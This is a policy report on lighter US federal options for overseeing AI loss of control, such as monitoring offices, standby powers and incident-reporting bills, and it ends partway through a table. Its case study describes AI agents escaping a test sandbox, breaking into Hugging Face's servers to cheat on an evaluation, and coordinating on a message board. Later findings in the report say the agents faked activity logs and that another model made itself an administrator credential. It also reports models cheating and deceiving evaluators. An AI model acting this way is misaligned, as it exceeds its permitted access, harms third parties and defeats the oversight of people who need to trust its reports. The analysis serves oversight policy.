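# Minimal Designation Options for US Oversight of AI Loss of Control

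## What are the lighter alternatives to full regulation, and what gap would they fill?

A few companies, most of them American, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These models increasingly work as agents that take a goal, write and run code, and carry on for hours with little supervision. One danger is that a model does something its developer never intended and cannot quickly stop. No US federal statute makes any agency responsible for addressing that danger.

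Full regulation would mean standing, binding safety requirements that the government enforces before harm occurs, such as licensing or official approval before release. As a lighter alternative, Congress could name an office that only monitors and reports, or enact a standby power that lies dormant until a stated condition (the trigger) is met. It could also write if-then commitments into law, so that if a model has capability X, development or release must wait until safeguards Y are in place. The monitoring office is the clearest case of minimal designation, which means making a federal office responsible for a risk while giving it few or no powers to regulate in normal times.

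### What loss of control means

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In misuse, by contrast, a person wants the harm and the system helps, as when somebody gets a chatbot to assist with a weapon. The damage may look the same, but the authorities face a different problem. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. When no human directed the break-in, there may be no such person to prosecute.

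Experts have not settled on one definition of loss of control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting such events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". The International AI Safety Report limits it to systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes episodes where the developer regains control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents that definition alongside the broader one in the European Union's code of practice, which covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

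Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI models, found no definition of loss of control that policymakers could use as it stood. Its 2025 paper, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, proposes three degrees instead. Deviation causes harm below the level of national consequences, bounded loss of control causes severe damage that is hard but not impossible to contain, and strict loss of control is both maximally severe and permanent.

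### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its public products. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internet-connected package server hosted by OpenAI.

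That server was the way out. Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory; in late May an OpenAI team sees both kinds of activity |
| July 4–8 | Agent traffic knocks Artifactory out; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing; agents get back online |
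| July 10–13 | Agents use exposed passwords and unknown software flaws to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags odd credential activity, and OpenAI begins stopping test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
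| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full account and a technical report; the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish their own investigation |

An internal research model that was never meant for release drove most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already deployed, also took part. The agents were trying to cheat on a test and went to Hugging Face because they inferred that the answers might be there, but none of their efforts improved their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from that set. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the hacking was outside their task and declined to join. Others raised the same objection but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

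In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. But according to the August account, Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion, and told the public, three days before OpenAI's alert went off. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since an agent first reached the internet. The staff who handled the July outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and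 made itself a new administrator credential.

OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". By the definition above, it was a mild loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI could not stop them until it noticed, which took days. On Apollo's scale, that looks like deviation. The cause is harder to classify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which a system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as agents whose coordination spirals out of control. The July agents defeated security controls on purpose, but they did so in pursuit of a test score.

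### The gap in federal law

No federal law made an office responsible for watching for an event like this, receiving reports of it or responding to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, but under agreements that companies are free to decline. The June executive order set up another voluntary arrangement, which lets developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking ability up to 30 days before wider release. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. In its June announcement of a reporting bill, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office wrote that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

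The White House has since obtained joint safety commitments from AI developers. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 3, the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, starting with hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

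State law provides some oversight. California, New York and Illinois have approved laws that make frontier developers publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules. The federal government can also improvise with general statutes, as it did in June when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The government therefore has some power to interrupt a model's availability, but no office has a legal duty to know when it should.

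### The main bills of 2026

Members of the House have put forward five texts that matter most here.

- The Great American AI Act is a draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in June. It has supplied material for other legislation: the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* identifies the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of it.
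- The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would make designated developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and attempts to evade human control to the Secretary of Commerce. Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows him as sole sponsor and the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.
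- The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and make large developers publish a frontier AI framework (a written plan for managing catastrophic risks), follow it and undergo audits. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on July 23 and it went to two committees; Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte formally on the new version.
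- The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would make large AI companies keep the ability to shut their models down and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. Rep. Ted Lieu (D-CA) introduced it on July 23 with Moran as co-sponsor, and it has not become law.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government-set safety standards. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline on November 19, and by December 4 it was a discussion draft, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

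All five were still proposals in early December. Bipartisan safety talks in the Senate had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

The bills also differ on what counts as loss of control, enough to classify the July incident differently. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, but never defines the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by someone who says they have no legal training, interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, with no need to show harm, which seems the natural reading. The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes some behavior that developers elicit solely through a test designed to produce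 it. ExploitGym was designed to produce hacking of practice targets, not of OpenAI's own network or another company, so the exclusion probably would not apply to the July incident.

The Kill Switch Act may not cover the July incident. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberate adversarial testing). The July agents began inside a structured test. They had arguably left it by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers, but the bill has no rule for when a test ends. The draft is dated July 13, three days before the intrusion became public.

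### From no action to licensing

The lightest option is for Congress to do nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson took that view in September, saying of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Voluntary schemes come next. They include the White House accord and the program in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which would let companies report AI flaws to a federal standards agency.

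An office that monitors and reports is the lightest option with any legal force. H.R. 9477 comes closest to it. Under the bill, Commerce could fine a developer for failing to report, but could not use the report to regulate that developer. Other agencies could use the information to respond to a danger under their existing powers. This option would not create any new power to make a company stop.

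A standby power lets officials act once a trigger occurs. Until then, the government sets no general safety standard, and officials can't respond to an incident they don't learn about. The Kill Switch Act would narrow these gaps a little by requiring companies to maintain shutdown controls and report incidents at all times.

If-then commitments take effect earlier, when a model reaches a measured level of ability, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They miss any danger that the tests do not measure. None of the five texts is a pure example. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to set their own risk thresholds and explain how they decide whether to deploy a model, but it would also let them decide what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

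As a whole, the FRONTIER Act is heavier than any of the three options because its registration and audit duties would apply all the time. The SAFE AI Act is heavier still, and Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the heaviest, since it would require a license for each advanced model before release. Only two of the five main texts are therefore light in the sense relevant here.

The case for lighter regulation is partly that it is easier to pass. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed while modest ones became law. The best-known failure, California's S.B. 1047, contained a shutdown requirement that later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all dropped. It is unclear whether that pattern still holds, since the newest federal proposals are the strongest so far. Critics also doubt that transparency alone is worth much. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans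 for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that visibility into AI companies will not be enough without binding federal standards, which the government should write.

### Two yardsticks: innovation cost and readiness

Innovation cost is the burden a rule puts on AI developers: money and staff time spent on compliance, delays to research and releases, exposure of trade secrets, and abandoned projects. A fair count excludes burdens that developers would have taken on anyway. After July, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training, a late stage of model building, on its latest models intended for release, although no AI statute required it to. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company described this as "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring the same pause would have added little to OpenAI's burden, but perhaps a great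 deal to that of a competitor that had no incident.

Readiness is the government's ability to detect a loss-of-control event, decide what to do and have its decision carried out in time. An office is not ready if it hears of an incident within hours but is only allowed to write it up, or if it can order a shutdown but learns of the incident from the news. How quickly the government must respond depends on how fast the agents act. In July, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers about a day after finding Hugging Face passwords. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

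## What would an office that only monitors and reports do?

A monitoring office mainly handles detection, the first part of readiness. It collects reports from developers, works out which ones matter and passes those to people with the power to act. How much it learns depends on drafting details, such as which models the reporting duty covers, when the reporting deadline starts to run and whether officials can check a developer's account. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) covers most of these in 16 pages.

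### A report's path under the AI Incident Reporting Act

Developers might have nothing to report for up to six months after the bill became law, because the U.S. House text gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Instead of setting a compute threshold, the bill requires the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model could engage in the behavior that developers must report. A company that modifies an existing model is also subject to the reporting duty if its changes push the model over a threshold.

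Designation could miss the models that matter most. The duty applies only to a "covered model", and an internal research model drove most of the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Because Commerce may not know that such a model exists, its regulations would have to designate models by description, such as any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

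The developer of a covered model would have to report:

- behavior suggesting that the model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, resist shutdown, gain unauthorized access or otherwise undermine human control;
- theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a credible attempt at theft, or an attempt by the model itself to move them out;
- an ability to enable serious cyberattacks;
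- an ability, shown without prompting, to speed up or automate AI research in ways that could have serious security implications;
- an ability to help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- near misses that would have posed a serious risk, where luck or an outsider prevented the harm and the developer's safeguards did not.

Commerce could add to the list by regulation. The entries on cyberattacks, AI research and weapons cover what a model can do, whether or not it has done it. A developer whose tests showed that a new model could break into critical infrastructure would have to tell Commerce even if the model was never released. H.R. 9477 would therefore provide some early warning of dangerous capabilities, although its title mentions only incidents.

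The developer must report within seven days of the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Commerce may shorten that period for first reports. It must require faster reporting when the activity presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill leaves the number of hours to the department. The first report only has to include what the developer knows at the time, including when it discovered the problem and which safeguard failed. The developer then files supplements as it learns more.

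If a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary of Commerce then has 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the chairs of six committees. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office described the 48-hour notice as also covering evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, but under the bill's text such evidence would qualify only if it presented such a risk. The text sets a 30-day limit for less urgent matters, but read literally, that limit applies only to supplemental reports, so Congress might never hear of a routine first report. This looks like a drafting error, which a committee could fix with a one-line change.

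In return, developers' reports are exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Officials may not use the reports to regulate the developer, and nobody may use them as evidence against it in a lawsuit or prosecution. The developer can still be held liable for the underlying event if a plaintiff or prosecutor can prove it from other information.

A developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offense. Commerce could inspect records, subpoena documents and testimony, and conduct investigations, but only to establish whether a developer had complied with the reporting law. For example, it could issue a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had hidden an escape, but probably not to find out why its sandbox failed.

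### The FRONTIER Act's four incidents

The FRONTIER Act has a shorter list of incidents and a shorter deadline. The July U.S. House text defines four critical safety incidents. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. The other three don't require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and the model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

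A developer must report within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovery. The duty covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so nobody has to designate anything first. Violations cost up to $1 million a day.

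Officials would also get two kinds of information that H.R. 9477 would not give them. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially through the same channel as developers. Large developers would send the government a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Starting in January 2028, Congress and the President would get an annual report with anonymized, aggregated details of the incidents.

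### What the states have received

Of these schemes, only California's is known to be in operation. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review every developer's report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public cannot obtain it through a records request.

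The number of reports received is unknown. Cal OES's submission page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count. The first annual summary is due in 2027 and, like the federal one, will contain only anonymized totals. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

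The one well-known test went badly. At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the OpenAI intrusion in July "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It fell short because nobody was hurt, and S.B. 53 counts a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury, as the National Law Review explains. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the same condition for stolen weights.

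S.B. 53 has a clause on models that deceive their developers, which applies even if no one is injured. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds closer to the kind of deception the law covers. But the law excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, so the clause may not have helped.

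New York has received no incident reports under its RAISE Act because the law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that this period starts when a company determines that an incident occurred. Under the version Hochul signed in December 2025, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that amendments in March brought some key definitions into line with California's. If those definitions include the injury requirement, New York's reporting deadline will be shorter than California's but won't apply to events like July's. Illinois has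 also approved a frontier AI law, S.B. 315.

California may soon widen its definition. OpenAI has asked the state to toughen S.B. 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*), and in November state officials recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act could preempt that effort, since its July text would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports instead. H.R. 9477 would leave state duties in place. California can already avoid double reporting because its emergency office can accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own.

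### The July incident on each clock

The time limit for reporting could have started in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw that agents were online, or on July 20, when the company linked those agents to the break-in. The table gives OpenAI's reporting deadline under each law from each starting point, had all four laws been in force. The May column assumes that the team saw the activity by May 31.

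| Law | Time allowed | Clock starts in late May | Clock starts July 20 | Would the incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | June 7 | July 27 | Probably, if Commerce had designated the models |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | June 3 | July 23 | Probably, as a loss of control |
| California S.B. 53 | 15 days | June 15 | August 4 | No, according to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | June 3 | July 23 | Doubtful |

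OpenAI told the public on July 21. If the reporting period began on July 20, every law would have allowed the company to report after the public already knew. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, but the difference would hardly have mattered in this case.

If the reporting deadline had run from May, Commerce would have received a report more than a month before the break-in. The case for that date under H.R. 9477 is fairly strong, because the agents had gained what the legal research group LawAI calls "the very access OpenAI intended to deny them", and unauthorized access is on the bill's list. The bill's exclusion for behavior that a test is designed to produce also does not cover a model in production deployment, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, or behavior that indicates what a model would do in production.

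Determining what the company knew is harder, because none of the federal texts specifies whether a company "knows" something when a single team does, or whether that team must also recognize it as reportable. Commerce could settle this in its regulations, which would probably achieve more than shortening the deadline.

Even then, it is unclear what officials would have done with a report in early June. They could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, and they had no way to guess that Hugging Face would be the target. The report would more likely have helped inside OpenAI, because writing it might have brought the May findings to the people who rebuilt the server in July and resumed testing.

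Under H.R. 9477, Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion first, would also have had no duty to report it and no official channel for doing so. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and, KQED reports, said it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, but it did not know whose agents they were. The FRONTIER Act and S.B. 53 both let the public submit reports. An office that received such a report and also had power to question developers could have asked each of the few companies with capable enough models whether the agents were theirs, and might have had an answer before July 20.

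### What developers would leave out

The main objection to a monitoring office is that it learns only what developers choose to tell it. H.R. 9477 partly addresses this with fines and subpoenas, but an office limited strictly to monitoring and reporting would have neither. Under the voluntary program in H.R. 9333, as House Science Committee Republicans describe it, federal agencies would collect flaw reports in a national database and develop common definitions. That could help researchers, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could choose not to take part.

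There is some evidence that companies keep quiet about incidents. Mission Local cites a Reuters report tying OpenAI to a previously undisclosed episode in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. In July KQED warned that Meta, Google DeepMind and others could have had similar events without disclosing them, and Meta disclosed one soon afterward. These cases became public through journalists or the companies themselves, so they don't show how many others there are.

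Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed, and in July OpenAI was not running the software that might have caught the agents. A reporting duty that begins when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" something gives developers no reason to look harder, and gives cynical ones a reason to look less. H.R. 9477 does not require monitoring. The FRONTIER Act is slightly better, because it would require large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

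The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so a company's lawyers could argue that an agent that escaped and was later caught was never really out of control. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pushed for containment language in the act in response to the Hugging Face incident (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

H.R. 9477 has the opposite problem because its entry on deception and evasion sets no minimum level of seriousness, and such behavior is common. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as LawAI recounts. One model, asked to update a web app, produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. That is an attempt to deceive an evaluator, in a test that was not designed to provoke deception. Taken literally, the bill could require a report each time a covered model did something like this. A small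 office could receive thousands of reports of petty cheating and miss the one about an agent on the open internet. The bill directs Commerce to minimize ambiguity and undue burden, so the regulations would need to set a threshold.

Reports are also of little use if nobody can compare them. The Federation of American Scientists, which has proposed a federal hub for AI incidents, criticizes the OECD's database for lacking a proper system for classifying incidents by type and context. A federal office could require every developer to use one format, and it could do this modest job well without regulatory powers.

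### The aviation comparison

The usual reply to the objection about silence is that confidential reporting has worked in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person filed a report within ten days, which gives people a good reason to report their own mistakes.

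H.R. 9477 borrows some of the aviation system. Its ban on using reports in court or for regulation is meant to make candor safe, and its duty to report near misses resembles aviation reporting. But the incentives differ. In aviation, hundreds of thousands of individuals can report, so if a captain stays silent, the first officer may still come forward. Under H.R. 9477, a handful of companies would report, each through its own lawyers. Pilots also value the waiver because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licenses. A light AI office has no safety rules, so the only penalties it can waive are those for failing to report.

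The National Transportation Safety Board comes close to an office that only monitors and reports, but it does not rely only on what airlines choose to tell it. Operators must notify the board immediately when an aircraft crashes, and it can examine the wreckage, take records and subpoena witnesses. It cannot issue safety rules or ground an airline. After an investigation, it publishes its findings and makes recommendations, which the FAA is free to reject.

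An office that only monitors and reports is the best answer to the objection, though it changes the proposal. Congress can give an office strong investigative powers but no power to regulate. The July incident shows what happens without such investigative powers. METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate because OpenAI gave them access, and they accepted its terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it had investigated the problem. "There's an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it," said Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

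An AI version of the crash investigator would need powers beyond those in H.R. 9477, which only cover checking compliance. It would need to be able to preserve logs, interview staff and examine the model after an incident, even if no one had broken the reporting law. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this power. After a critical safety incident, the government could require one of the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment by a licensed outside organization, and could then see the unredacted results. In November members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Whether the board could investigate incidents in this way would depend on its power to compel evidence.

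A crash is hard to hide, and its wreckage is harder to lose than logs. An AI incident that stays inside a company's own servers may leave no outside trace, so even an investigator with subpoena power needs someone to tell it where to look.

### Whistleblowers

That person will usually be an employee. The OpenAI staff who saw the agents' activity in May had no federal office to call.

S.B. 53 covers this situation better than either federal bill. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it bars frontier developers from adopting policies that stop covered employees from raising concerns, openly or anonymously. It also exempts the employees' reports from public-records requests. Before it passed, though, legislators removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Leaving out contractors matters if AI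 companies hire outsiders to test their models, since those testers may be the first to see a model misbehave.

Neither H.R. 9477 nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act protects whistleblowers, although an employee could use the latter's public channel and risk the company finding out. Adding a ban on retaliation and a channel that bypasses the employer would give the office a second source of information without creating any safety standard for developers. It would also make the subpoena power in H.R. 9477 more useful, because Commerce would know which company's records to ask for.

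## Where would the office sit, and what would it need?

A monitoring office would need to be able to interpret developers' logs. CAISI is the government's main office for testing frontier models, so the first decision in any plan is whether to build on CAISI or start somewhere else.

### CAISI's position in 2026

The Biden administration created CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and told the office to focus on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and on foreign models. Testing continued, but CAISI still has no founding statute, and companies don't have to act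 on its findings.

CAISI is also small. It has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and only $10 million of that is an ordinary appropriation. The rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no direct regulatory powers either, gets almost six times as much money and has more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have passed on some findings privately. Still, money and staff probably explain a good part of the gap.

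CAISI has also had a bad year politically. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. In May Commerce took down a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Chris Fall, who was leading CAISI by then, has since left, and so has Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who headed its AI safety work.

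The events around Mythos and Fable in June suggest that CAISI's expertise counted for little. The office seems to have tested the technology days before Commerce's export controls led Anthropic to take it offline. Yet Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. On the readiness yardstick, this is a failure between detecting and deciding, because the government had people who understood the model but made its decision largely without them.

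### Who does what under the June 2 order

The White House's June 2 executive order did little to repair this. Earlier drafts of its voluntary early-access scheme for models with advanced hacking ability had set the period at 90 days before release, and the final order cut it to 30, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technologists in federal jobs, describes how the order divides the work:

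- The Treasury Department runs a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and decides which patches go out first. It also co-leads the early-access scheme.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models the scheme covers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, strengthens the defenses of civilian agencies. With Treasury and the NSA, it leads work on a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability.
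- NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted on the benchmark and the scheme.

A companion memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI in the national security agencies. It gives the NSA and the Energy Department several more tasks and does not mention Commerce.

None of these jobs amounts to watching for loss of control. The benchmark is relevant because a model that hacks well has more ways out of a sandbox. But it measures what a model can do when asked, and the problem in July was that the agents did things nobody had asked for. A model that is mediocre at hacking but deceives its operators could fall outside the scheme.

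The division of work could also change quickly. Six months before Horizon described Treasury's new role in AI policy, the department had very little to do with the subject. It took on the role after Bessent took up the threat that Mythos posed to banks. Horizon expects that a comparable scare in biology would bring in different agencies. That may be a reasonable way to handle surprises, but it leaves no one responsible for watching for dangers before they cause a scare.

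### Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy

Three departments are plausible homes for a permanent office.

| | Commerce (CAISI) | Homeland Security (CISA) | Energy (national laboratories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Testing frontier models | Defending networks and handling cyber incidents | Supercomputing; nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| Classified information | Works with the NSA on evaluations | Co-leads the classified hacking benchmark | Runs classified facilities that already host frontier models |
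| Independence | The White House has removed one head and blocked publications | No recent Senate-confirmed director | Outside operators run the laboratories, but the department funds them |
| Conflict of mission | Exists to promote economic growth | Relies on companies' cooperation for much of its work | Uses and promotes AI, and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies |

Commerce's stated purpose is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", which could make it reluctant to pass on bad news about a leading American industry. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason. The concern is fair, but an office with no power to restrict a model would rarely have to choose between growth and safety. The conflict would be much greater if the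 Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend a model, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

CISA's advantage is that it already deals with incidents. In 2022 Congress gave it the job of collecting reports of serious cyberattacks from critical infrastructure within 72 hours, so it has had to think about reporting forms, deadlines and triage. The July intrusion looked like a cyberattack to Hugging Face, so CISA would have been a sensible place to report it. CISA would be less suited to handling a report of a model that had faked its test results without breaking into anything. It is also badly weakened. By June, when Horizon wrote its guide, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. It had also missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule needed to implement the 2022 reporting law.

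Energy has the best facilities. Its laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, and its three nuclear weapons laboratories have expertise in dangers too sensitive for a company to describe in ordinary email. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was also in doubt, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested Energy as one possible home for testing whether models could help people build weapons. But Energy also runs the Genesis Mission, the government's flagship program for using AI in science, so it would have a stake in the success of the systems it oversaw. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because of a similar conflict, since the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Energy later inherited the promotional role.

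The NSA already has part of the job, and few agencies can match its technical skill. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models instead. They have a good case when it comes to loss of control, because a monitoring office would be useful largely for telling other companies, Congress and sometimes the public what went wrong, and an intelligence agency is poorly suited to that.

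Commerce is probably the best home for an office that only monitors and reports. CAISI already works with the developers, and evaluating models is closer to what the office would do than defending networks or designing weapons. The departures of Fall and Christiano have weakened this argument since the spring. An office in Commerce could still borrow the resources it lacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Great American AI Act draft would have NIST and Energy set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies. That would give Commerce's staff access to Energy's machines without moving anyone.

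### What the bills would create

Congress has three detailed texts to choose from, and they differ most in whether the office could pay its staff.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | H.R. 9363, House Science Committee (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
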